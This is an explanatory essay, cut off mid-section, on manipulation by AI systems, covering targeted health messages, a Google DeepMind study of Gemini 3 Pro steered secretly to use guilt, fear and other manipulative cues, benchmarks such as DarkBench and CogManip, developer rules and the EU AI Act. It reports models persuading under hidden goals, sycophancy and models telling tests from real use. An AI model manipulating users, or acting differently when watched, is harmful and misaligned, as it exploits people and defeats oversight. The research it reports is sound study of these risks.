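Targeting removes a check that protects people who don't notice a problem themselves. Many people read a poster in a waiting room, and if it exaggerates, one of them may complain. But when an anxious patient gets version E and her calmer neighbour gets version A, the neighbour doesn't know that anyone received a different text, and the patient can't easily tell that hers is unusual.

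Political targeting can also mislead people without any false statements. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026) gives the example of a politician who has made hundreds of statements. Software shows each voter only the statement closest to their values, so each may conclude that the politician shares their priorities. Voters could discover the truth by comparing what they were shown, but they don't know that others saw different statements.

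Matz and colleagues point out that once a system writes a new message for each person, it is nearly impossible to reconstruct what each one saw. They would rather hold advertisers and platforms to an overall standard than check each ad. Wei and colleagues propose that systems log which signals the model received, when it received them, and what its instructions were. The remedy is easier for a health service with six versions of a text, which could publish all six along with the rule that decides who gets which.

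Secrecy of this kind doesn't make a message manipulative by itself. A letter from a consultant is private, and nobody objects. If the service wrote to each patient honestly, it would do no harm that nobody else read the message. The objection is stronger when the sender depends on the secrecy. A service that would be embarrassed to publish version E beside version A probably knows that the anxious patient would see her own text differently if she read both.

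### Information given for another purpose

The patient typed her questions into the symptom checker to find out whether she was ill, not to help anyone persuade her. Helen Nissenbaum, one of Susser's co-authors, argues that privacy depends on "contextual integrity", meaning that information moves in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. It is normal for a symptom checker to pass a warning sign to a doctor, but not to pass a patient's fears to the software that writes reminders.

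Chatbots make this problem bigger. Kellogg Insight quotes Jacob Teeny, one of Matz's co-authors, as saying that people write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, which leaves a record of private thoughts that advertisers would find very useful. A chatbot could also prompt people to reveal those thoughts. Some people in Akbulut and colleagues' study disclosed more without noticing it, which shows how gradual this could be.

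Misusing data and manipulating someone are still different wrongs. If the service used the patient's symptom-checker history to send her version A, it would arguably invade her privacy, but the text would contain only facts. The misuse contributes to manipulation when the sender bypasses the reader's judgement by using information she doesn't know it has. If a friend mentions her insomnia, she can take into account that she told him about it, but she can't do that with a text that seems to describe her by chance.

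Research on disclosure somewhat supports treating the source of the data as a separate problem. When Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads to suit different personalities, the ads that matched people's personalities kept their advantage. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which pop-up warnings on political ads did not eliminate the advantage of targeting. But Simchon and colleagues cite research in which ads lost much of their effect when people learned that the advertiser had, without their consent, used outside data or inferred things about them. People may accept a message tailored to them but object to how the sender got the information to tailor it.

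Even a clear warning may leave people unable to judge how a system is influencing them. Halfway through their experiment, Wei and colleagues told participants that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupils. One participant said afterwards, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that systems show a visible sign whenever they are using such data, and let people turn off that use without losing access to the service.

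### Good teachers and doctors tailor too

The case for targeting is that irrelevant messages waste people's time and may not help them decide. A patient with asthma has more reason to fear flu than most people, and a text that tells her so is more useful than version A. Teachers choose examples their pupils will recognise, and good doctors explain a risk differently to a nervous patient and to a statistician. In the conspiracy dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo also tailored its answers to each believer's own reasons. Akbulut and colleagues add that personalisation can make technology easier to use for people who would otherwise struggle with it.

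A generic message isn't neutral either. Somebody wrote it with a typical reader in mind, and it serves other readers less well.

This reply succeeds against the view that all tailoring is manipulation. But it doesn't justify every form of tailoring, because good teachers and doctors mostly adapt a message to help the person understand it. Doctors can also use what they know about a patient to get past her judgement, like the surgeon who chose to quote the survival rate. The patient at least knows her doctor has read her notes. She can ask why he is telling her this, and he has a professional duty to act in her interests. An advertiser has no such duty, and someone who replies to a text message with a question may not get an answer.

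Targeting should therefore be judged by what the tailoring adds, as two of the ads that ChatGPT wrote for the weekend in Rome show. The one for extraverts described the nightlife and the chance to make friends, which are real reasons for a sociable person to go. The one for people low in conscientiousness included the line "who cares about schedules and plans?" and suggested some shopping. It gave careless people little new information about Rome and encouraged them to be careless with their money, making use of a trait that may lead them to regret the trip. By Klenk's standard, only the software's reason for choosing each ad would count, but a reader has good grounds to prefer the ad for extraverts.

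The same distinction applies to the other kinds of targeting. Texting people first because they have asthma selects them for a medical reason, whereas texting them first because they rarely say no selects them for compliance. Coaching software can use signs of stress to suggest a break, but a sales system can use the same data to wait until someone is too tired to argue.

### Moving version E across the line

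Version E uses a fear the patient revealed for another purpose, contains no facts about flu, and offers relief as the reward for booking. In its favour, the relief may be real, the vaccine is probably good for her, and she can ignore the text without penalty. This makes it a borderline case of manipulation, and small changes to the system could make it clearly manipulative or clearly acceptable even if the wording stayed the same.

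Timing could make the text manipulative. If the software sent a patient a flu vaccine text at two in the morning, minutes after she had asked about chest pain, it would reach her when she was least able to weigh it. It would also be misleading, since a flu vaccine won't settle a worry about her heart. Repetition could also make the text manipulative, for example if a patient didn't book and the software nagged her with "Still lying awake?" three nights in a row.

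How the software chose the wording also matters. If it tried forty versions on anxious patients and kept the one that led to the most bookings, it could have found the text that calms them or the one that alarms them most. The service couldn't tell which from bookings alone, but it could ask a sample of patients how worried they feel before and after reading the text. If the extra bookings come from people whose worry has increased, the message works by frightening them, and the service should withdraw it.

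To move version E the other way, the service could ask for permission when people use the symptom checker, then respond to what they asked rather than to how they seem to feel. A healthy 30-year-old who had agreed might receive: "You asked us about flu complications. Serious ones are uncommon in healthy people your age, and the vaccine makes them less likely still. Book here if you'd like it, or reply STOP and we won't use your questions again." The text is still tailored, but she can see what it is based on, and it doesn't depend on a guess about how anxious she is, which may be wrong if, for example, she was asking for her mother.

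That text would reassure some anxious patients, and they would decide not to bother with the vaccine. If the service went back to the original version E for that reason, it would be relying on their worry to fill its appointments.

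## Can manipulation by an AI model be measured, and what limits do developers set?

Bookings alone can't show whether version E works by calming patients or by frightening them. Companies that build language models have the same problem on a larger scale. Before they release a model, they can apply a process test to what it writes or an outcome test to what people believe and do afterwards. A large Google DeepMind study used both tests and found that the results of one poorly predicted the results of the other.

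### One model, three subjects, three countries

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. They ran one experiment on public policy, one on investment and one on health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they might rate their support for letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance experiments, they split an imaginary sum, £1,000 in the UK, between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects.

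The researchers then divided them at random into three groups of about equal size. Two groups talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. For the first group, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics (explicit steering). For the second, they gave it no such tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone (non-explicit steering). The third group, the control, did not talk to the AI and instead turned over a set of cards with short arguments on them.

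Afterwards everyone gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give some of their bonus (£3 in the UK) to a campaign group. In the others, they could ask to speak to an adviser, and then stake a small bonus on their investment plan or exchange some of it for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented all the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end. To stop participants from looking up the campaign groups, the researchers didn't let them leave the browser window, so they couldn't check Gemini's claims either.

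Akbulut and colleagues counted changes of belief in two ways. People who started on the opposite side from the chatbot or cards had "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started on the same side, or at exactly 50, had a "strengthened" belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for instance from 60 to 80. These cut-offs are crude, since a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 does not.

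### Eight cues and an AI judge

To measure the process, the researchers counted how often Gemini's replies contained any of eight manipulative cues, chosen after consulting outside experts:

- **appeals to guilt**, which make people feel that they are doing wrong, even by not acting;
- **appeals to fear**, which exaggerate real dangers or invent new ones;
- **othering and maligning**, which blame an outside group without good grounds;
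- **doubt in the environment**, which undermines trust in other people, the news or institutions;
- **doubt in perception**, which makes people question their own memory or abilities;
- **false promises** of a reward that is unlikely to arrive;
- **social conformity pressure**, to do as others do;
- **false urgency or scarcity**.

Version D of the vaccine message is a clear example of the last cue. Version F would mostly go undetected because impersonation isn't on the list, though a bot that poses as a patient may add some pressure to conform. Invented statistics aren't on the list either.

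Another language model, acting as the judge, checked every reply in the policy experiments against definitions and examples of each cue. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of replies with explicit steering and 8.8 per cent without it. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common. There are no figures for finance and health, because the researchers had tested the judge only on policy conversations.

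Gemini still had a secret goal in the conversations that produced the 8.8 per cent figure, so it doesn't show how often Gemini manipulates people in ordinary use. When the researchers had a language model play the participant, the rates were 64.5 per cent with explicit steering, 22.3 per cent without it, and 1.9 per cent when Gemini was only supposed to help the person decide. The simulated participants evidently drew out more cues than real people did, so these rates don't apply directly to real conversations. But the gap between 22.3 and 1.9 per cent suggests that most of these cues came from the goal the researchers had set.

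The reliability of such rates depends on the judge. On clear examples labelled by university experts, the judge was right 94.8 per cent of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with two human labellers only 57.3 per cent of the time. The human labellers weren't necessarily right, though. When experts labelled a few of the hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while their agreement with the other humans was slightly below 0.

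Even the results on the clear examples imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of replies that contained no cue. If it did so in the real conversations, roughly half of the 8.8 per cent would be false alarms. The true error rate is probably lower, because the judge flagged only 1.9 per cent of replies, rightly or wrongly, in the simulated conversations without a persuasive goal. Still, whether a model met a rule such as "no more than 5 per cent of replies may contain a cue" would depend heavily on who built the judge. Using one judge to compare two versions of a model is safer, because its mistakes should affect both similarly.

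### More cues, but not reliably more effect

The table shows the percentage of people in each group who changed their minds or gave up money, calculated from the study's counts. The "flipped" rows include only people who started on the opposite side, and the "strengthened" rows include everyone else.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
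| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the rate of cues, yet the two AI groups did not differ significantly on any outcome, including petition signing. Both changed more beliefs and won more signatures than the cards did. The difference in donations could be due to chance.

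Explicit steering did have a significantly larger effect on three measures: strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. More cues might explain this, but nobody counted the cues in those conversations. The researchers also told Gemini not to deceive people in the non-explicit condition, but gave no such instruction in the explicit condition. Without that instruction, a model may persuade better for reasons unrelated to the eight cues.

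Not all the cues were associated with more persuasion. People were less likely to move toward Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number they tested. Resistance could also have led to the appeals to guilt, if Gemini used them mainly on people who were already resisting. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning which cue the model uses.

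Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference in tactics. In the policy experiments, they rated the chatbot's helpfulness 4.25 out of 5 without explicit steering and 4.24 with it, and their rating of its balance fell only from 3.70 to 3.50. A developer who relied on user complaints would therefore miss most of the manipulation the judge found.

### Biased cards and small stakes

Akbulut and colleagues report that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This ranking depends on the control cards, which were also one-sided. In the health experiments, for instance, people saw three good reviews of one supplement and three bad reviews of the other. The figures therefore measure the effect of a conversation with Gemini relative to biased cards, and probably understate its effect relative to no persuasion at all.

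The cards also worked much better in health, where they strengthened the beliefs of 58 per cent of people, than in finance, where they did so for only 17 per cent. This may be because a focus group's reviews are more convincing than an analyst's notes. Among people who talked to the explicitly steered model, beliefs strengthened most often in health and least often in finance.

Gemini's responses may also have been more restrained on health. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, and the researchers suspect that its built-in safeguards made it stick closely to its instructions.

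Results from one country did not reliably predict results in another. India differed significantly from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. In policy and health, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more likely to sign up or pay. However, these comparisons combine the AI groups with the people who saw cards, so they show that people responded differently to the whole task, not that Gemini manipulated Indian participants more. The policy questions also differed, with farm subsidies in India and high-speed rail in the UK.

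The stakes were deliberately low because talking people into losing their savings would be unethical. Signing a petition or risking a pound is better evidence of persuasion than a questionnaire answer, but neither shows that the same conversation would persuade someone to move their pension.

The study also cannot show that anyone ended up worse off. Someone who switched to the steadier of two invented funds may have made a good choice. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have changed their minds in response to legitimate arguments as well as manipulative cues.

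### Benchmarks without human participants

Recruiting ten thousand people is slow and expensive, so most tests examine only the text a model produces. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of dark pattern. Three AI judges found the targeted pattern in 48 per cent of replies on average. The most common was "sneaking", or changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it, which appeared in 79 per cent. Sycophancy, or bending the truth to suit the user's views, appeared in only 13 per cent.

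The models tested are now old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the design has problems that later tests share. The prompts were adversarial, so the results show what a model can be pushed into doing rather than what a typical user encounters. One of the six patterns, harmful generation, includes writing misinformation at a user's request, which may be dangerous but doesn't manipulate that user. The judges may also have been biased, since a Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the GPT and Claude judges did.

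In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in whole conversations. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, such as a retiree deciding where to put a pension, and had each model talk to a simulated user for four turns. An AI judge scored the use of 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency and encouraging dependency, each from 0 to 10. Four models averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite similar general ability. Yue and colleagues take this as a sign that a capable model need not be manipulative.

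This benchmark measures how a model behaves under specific instructions, which is narrower than its natural tendency to manipulate. The researchers gave every model a hidden target and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the target, so a high score may mostly reflect obedience. When they instead told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, it did less to encourage dependency and used less emotional blackmail.

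The judge could also see each model's private reasoning, and the researchers told it that even one extra sentence of empathy could be manipulation and that it should not give a score of 0 lightly. With those instructions, it will find manipulation nearly everywhere. One of the 15 strategies is hiding a goal behind a neutral manner, and DeepSeek's score for that strategy rose after the researchers told the model to be objective. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.459 with those of human annotators, after adjusting for how harshly each annotator marked. That is clearly better than chance, but much too weak to rely on when calling a particular conversation manipulative.

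Yue and colleagues also found that simulated users resisted less when manipulation scores were higher, with a very strong correlation of −0.89. This tells us little about people, because the researchers had instructed the simulated user to waver 30 to 60 per cent of the time whenever the AI touched on a weakness, and because the same judge rated both the manipulation and the resistance.

### Why a change of mind is not enough

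Shen and colleagues tested whether such detectors predict how much real people's beliefs change. They used methods from four earlier projects to score the 1,035 conversations from their experiment on hidden aims. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to belief change, and the correlation was weak (0.137). The scores for deceptive language, unfairness and manipulative tactics had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04.

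Asking a language model to predict the change directly worked better. The best model, GPT-4o, reached a correlation of 0.46, but its predictions were still off by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Assuming that nobody had changed their mind would have been off by about 16. Information about people's personalities and backgrounds didn't improve its predictions.

Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors can still be useful, since spotting a manipulative tactic is a different task from predicting its effect. But a developer can't use a low score as evidence that a model doesn't change people's beliefs.

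A developer could measure how far people's opinions move instead of relying on detectors. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes close to this. Its definition of "persuasion and manipulation" mentions unfair influence, but the report counts a significant shift of opinion as success, however the model achieved it. The targets in its new experiments were other language models. In one test, all ten models moved the target's opinion in the intended direction in at least 82 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did so in 98.8 per cent. In a second test, on changing votes, success ranged from 65 to 94 per cent. The ranking of models depended on the test, with ByteDance's Doubao having the lowest rate in the first and the highest in the second.

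The trouble with this measure is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose three patients each rate their willingness to have a flu vaccine at 30 out of 100, because they believe that the jab causes flu:

| What the chatbot does | Rating afterwards | Opinion-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains accurately that the injected vaccine has no live virus, and mentions the side effects | 70 | +40 |
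| Says falsely that stocks are nearly gone and that an unvaccinated neighbour has just died | 70 | +40 |
| Tells the same two lies to a patient who doesn't believe them | 30 | 0 |

The first two chatbots get the same score, although one corrected a mistake and the other frightened someone with lies. The third looks harmless only because its target was alert. A company trying to lower its model's score would have as much reason to make the honest chatbot less convincing as to stop the dishonest one from lying.

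The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose has the same problem. They trained two small models to resist persuasion, which reduced the average shift in the models' opinions by 62 and 49 per cent. That is useful against a manipulator, but a model that ignored every argument, including good ones, would score best on this measure.

Akbulut and colleagues count cues as well as opinion shifts. This method distinguishes the second chatbot from the first and detects the third. It would still miss a chatbot that persuades with false statistics, so a fuller test would also check the chatbot's factual claims. The test could then check whether people's choices fit what they had earlier said they wanted, as Bogliacino and colleagues did with data protection.

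All these tests also depend on a model behaving the same way when tested as it does in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. A company would therefore also need to examine samples of real conversations, which raises questions about users' privacy.

### Google's capability level

Google treats manipulation as one of the severe risks a new model might pose. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for it in September. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the concern is models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Google DeepMind (2026) still called the level "exploratory" the following March, when it published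 the study by Akbulut and colleagues.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, contains the current rules. Before releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each critical level. An alert threshold below each level is meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. If a model reaches the threshold, Google assesses the risk and plans a response, usually more safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the threshold instead.

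Google can still release a model that reaches the critical level if it concludes that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. To do so, it needs a safety case, a structured argument that the release is safe. It may consider, among other factors, whether other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This reasoning has some merit, but if every company followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all.

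The new version also added lower "tracked" levels, meant to catch risks that are significant but not severe. Google set these for biological and similar weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation, so manipulation that does moderate harm to many people has no level of its own.

The study by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of the tests that Google ran for this framework. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level for manipulation. Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion because the framework doesn't define "substantially" with a number. In the study, explicit steering multiplied the odds of a strengthened belief in finance by 4.76 compared with the cards, but readers can't tell from the framework how large an increase would be too much. Google acknowledges that its assessments involve some subjective analysis. An outside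 critique, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little external accountability.

The level also concerns large-scale harm caused by people who misuse a model. A clinic that sends version D to 4,000 patients is far below that scale, so a rule against such messages has to come from another source.

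### Rules for the model and rules for the customer

OpenAI used to track persuasion in a similar way, but in April 2025 it removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Google's document. It now relies on rules about behaviour. The December 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should act, prohibits the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation or by leaving out relevant facts. The assistant may write ordinary political persuasion, but not content that exploits the particular characteristics of a person or group for political ends.

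OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid customers to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. They also forbid political campaigning and lobbying. On its face, the ban on campaigning would exclude a campaign chatbot even if everything it told voters were true.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution, a long statement of principles for its model Claude. Under it, Claude may change people's minds through evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. One suggested check is whether Claude would be comfortable telling the person how it is influencing them. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict it in many ways but cannot turn it against the product's users, for example by having it create false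 urgency.

These principles are close to a process test. They would allow version C if Maria's illness was typical, and they don't treat emotion as suspect in itself. The check is less reliable because someone who uses guilt openly, as Janice's father did, could pass it.

The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude itself asserts. If a user asks for help with a one-sided speech, Claude should consider whether the speech would do harm. Anthropic's usage policy sets further limits for customers. The version in force since September 2025 forbids deceptive election content and voter targeting, but no longer bans campaign and lobbying material in general. So an honest campaign leaflet could be acceptable to Anthropic but not to OpenAI.

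| Developer | What the rules forbid | What triggers action | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (framework) | Releasing a model at the critical level without adequate safeguards | Test results and expert opinion that reach an alert threshold | How much change is "substantial", and what risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI (Model Spec, usage policies) | Covert steering by the model; manipulation and political campaigning by customers | A request that conflicts with the rules, or misuse that the company detects | When selective emphasis becomes manipulation |
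| Anthropic (constitution, usage policy) | Exploiting weaknesses or biases; deceptive election content and voter targeting by customers | A request that conflicts with the principles, or misuse that the company detects | Whether an emotional appeal is accurate and relevant |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a numerical limit on manipulation, such as a maximum rate of manipulative cues. This avoids relying on an unreliable judge, but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model follows the rules. Tests like those of Akbulut and colleagues could help if a company published the results for each new model and used the same cues and judge every time.

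The effect of a model's rules also depends on what the model knows. If a manager at the health service asked for a text about a shortage but mentioned that the fridges were full, a model following either company's principles should refuse to write version D. If the manager typed only "we're running low, please write a reminder", the model would have no reason to object. It can't check the stock, so the service would have to do that before sending the text.

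## When does the EU AI Act forbid manipulation?

The EU's AI Act is a law, so developers can't rewrite it the way OpenAI rewrote its own rules when it stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. The Act binds the businesses and public bodies that use AI models as well as the companies that build them. Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers exploiting vulnerable people.

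According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first proposal for point (a) covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. Without those amendments the ban would have covered little, since subliminal messages have weak effects at best. The European Commission explains how it reads both bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

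### Four conditions and a causal link

A practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques";
- the techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour;
- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

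The European Commission adds that there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the distortion, and between the distortion and the harm. The Act therefore forbids a message only if it fails both a process test and an outcome test.

The first condition is usually easy to meet. It covers both the company that supplies a system (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). A health service in an EU country that builds its own messaging software is both. But the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce its output, which excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. If a manager typed version D, with its invented shortage, and an ordinary booking system sent it to everyone on a list, the Act would not apply, even though patients would read the same false claim. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific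 research and people using AI for purely personal purposes.

### Which techniques count

The Act doesn't define the three kinds of technique, so the European Commission defines them in its guidelines. Subliminal techniques influence people in ways they don't notice. The Commission uses "subliminal" much more broadly than psychologists do. Its examples include flashing images too quickly to see, but also drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another.

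Manipulative techniques are designed, or objectively aim, to change people's behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting a bias or a psychological weakness. The Act's preamble includes influence that people notice but cannot resist, so a chatbot that openly makes a user feel guilty could qualify. On this point the Act is broader than the account of manipulation as hidden influence.

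Deceptive techniques use false or misleading information. The Commission is lenient about errors that language models make by accident if the company has warned users and built in safeguards. This leniency doesn't extend to systems meant for sensitive areas such as health or elections, so a company whose vaccine chatbot invents a statistic is at greater legal risk than a bookshop whose chatbot makes up the plot of a novel.

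### Why nobody has to intend it

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can apply even if nobody intended the system to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" seems to require such intent. A system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they earn a reward. The guidelines cite Micah Carroll and colleagues on this point, and the Commission's reasoning also resembles Klenk's view that manipulation needs a purpose but not an intention. The third condition doesn't require intent either, because the Act covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour.

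Manipulation that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. If two companion apps learned to make the same desperate plea, the company that had tested its app thoroughly might escape the ban, while a company that hadn't tested its app might not. A message's legality therefore depends partly on the provider's precautions, which its reader can't see.

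A court could also read "purposefully" more literally than the Commission does. The Commission says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. A company facing such a fine would cite that passage.

### Material distortion

The term "materially distorting" behaviour comes from consumer law. In the AI Act, it means "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made. According to the European Commission, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system may be affecting their behaviour to make an informed decision.

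An authority normally considers how the average member of the targeted group would react. That standard works badly when software writes a different message for each person, so the Commission also lets authorities consider particular individuals.

The authority has to prove only that the technique was likely to change someone's decision, not that it did. This makes the condition much easier to apply. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, for example, nobody could say which of the people who accepted the plan after a mild dark pattern would have refused a plain offer, and the Act wouldn't require an authority to identify them.

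In addition to such a result, an authority would need evidence that the design impaired people's judgement, because a clear explanation can change decisions too. One example is the finding by Bogliacino and colleagues that hidden terms led people to choose against their stated values.

### When is harm significant?

The Act does not define significant harm. The European Commission includes physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and tells authorities to consider:

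- how severe the harm is;
- the context, and whether effects build up over time;
- how intense the harm is and how many people it affects;
- how vulnerable those people are;
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

Injuries, serious illness and self-harm are significant. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally are not, though they might be if the victims are children.

The ban also depends on a causal link between the prohibited technique and the harm. The Commission asks whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. In one of its examples, a wellbeing chatbot exploits users' weaknesses to push them into exercising without rest or water, and somebody has a heart attack. This would break the ban even if the chatbot's makers meant well. But if a chatbot's accurate advice to take up running led to a heart attack, the ban would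 not apply, because the chatbot used no prohibited technique.

Benefits can also outweigh harm. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking. Quitting is unpleasant, but the discomfort is temporary and the health benefits are large, so the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm and the ban does not apply. Many philosophers would still call this manipulation, even though it is for the smoker's own good.

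### Vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". Again, the ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It doesn't require any particular technique, or proof that the system appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that the people protected may already be less able to make such a decision.

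The Commission's examples of prohibited exploitation include a toy that rewards children for climbing furniture or handling sharp objects, and software that targets people in poor postcodes with adverts for predatory loans. The system has to make use of the vulnerability, so the ban doesn't cover an app that disabled people can't operate because it is badly designed.

The three categories do not cover every vulnerability. Extreme poverty counts as a social or economic situation, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count too. Loneliness does not count, because anyone can be lonely. A system that exploits lonely people could still break Article 5(1)(a), but an authority would have to prove that the system used a prohibited technique and appreciably impaired their ability to decide.

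### Lawful persuasion

The bans don't apply to what the European Commission calls lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion appeals to reason or emotion, but it also gives people relevant, accurate information, is open about the system's purpose, and lets them judge for themselves. The Commission says manipulation is mostly covert, exploits weaknesses, and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense.

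Consent can make an otherwise forbidden technique permissible. The Commission would accept a language course that teaches vocabulary through subliminal messages if learners were told about the messages and freely agreed to them. The Act's preamble makes a similar allowance for medical treatment, for example when the patient explicitly consents. This would hardly cover version D, because being on a clinic's list does not mean consenting to a false warning.

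Under the Act's preamble, advertising is not manipulative in itself, and the Commission takes the same view of adverts that AI personalises to people's preferences. A shop that shows running shoes to runners, for example, is using their preferences to choose products they might find useful. The Commission contrasts this open use of preferences with a system that secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to give in. Complying with data protection and consumer law makes a practice more likely to be lawful persuasion, but doesn't guarantee it.

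Parts of the Commission's description of persuasion are hard to apply to advertising. Few adverts explain how the system behind them works, and many benefit the seller more than the buyer, so little advertising would qualify as persuasion if authorities required every item in the description. They don't have to, because an advert that falls short is still legal unless it meets all four conditions of the ban.

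### Versions D, E and F

The table applies the conditions to the three most doubtful vaccine messages, assuming that an AI system wrote and sent them.

| Condition | D: false scarcity | E: inferred anxiety | F: bot as patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | Yes, deceptive | Probably, manipulative | Yes, deceptive |
| Material distortion | Likely | Depends on the patient | Likely |
| Significant harm | No | Not from one text | No |
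| Exploits age, disability or social situation | No | Only if her anxiety is a disability | No |
| Banned by Article 5 | No | Probably not | No |

Version D gives patients false information to hurry them, which is a fairly clear case of the second and third conditions. It fails the fourth because the likely result is a sore arm and some protection against flu. Patients who discover the lie may stop trusting the clinic, which could do real harm, but the Act covers only harm that results from the distorted decision, not from discovering the lie. If a private clinic used the same words to sell an untested treatment for €6,000, the harm could be significant and the message would probably be illegal.

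Version E resembles an example of manipulation in the European Commission's guidelines: a system that builds persuasive messages from someone's personal data or exploits their individual weaknesses. It is less clear that the text impairs the recipient's judgement, since it might calm her enough to think. A single text is also unlikely to do significant harm. The harm could be significant if the software wrote every night to a patient with severe health anxiety, and she kept going back to the symptom checker until she could no longer sleep or work. A long-term anxiety disorder, unlike an ordinary tendency to worry, might also count as a disability, which would make Article 5(1)(b) relevant.

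In version F, Sam deceives patients about who is writing and falsely claims to have had the vaccine. The Commission's example of impersonation is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to scam someone. Sam doesn't imitate a real person, but the false testimony is still a deceptive technique. As with version D, the harm condition is not met. But Sam also answers replies, which is riskier than sending the first text. A health service should foresee that if a patient mentioned chest pain and Sam said, "I had that too and it went away," she might stay at home during a heart attack.

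### Does the ban let most manipulation through?

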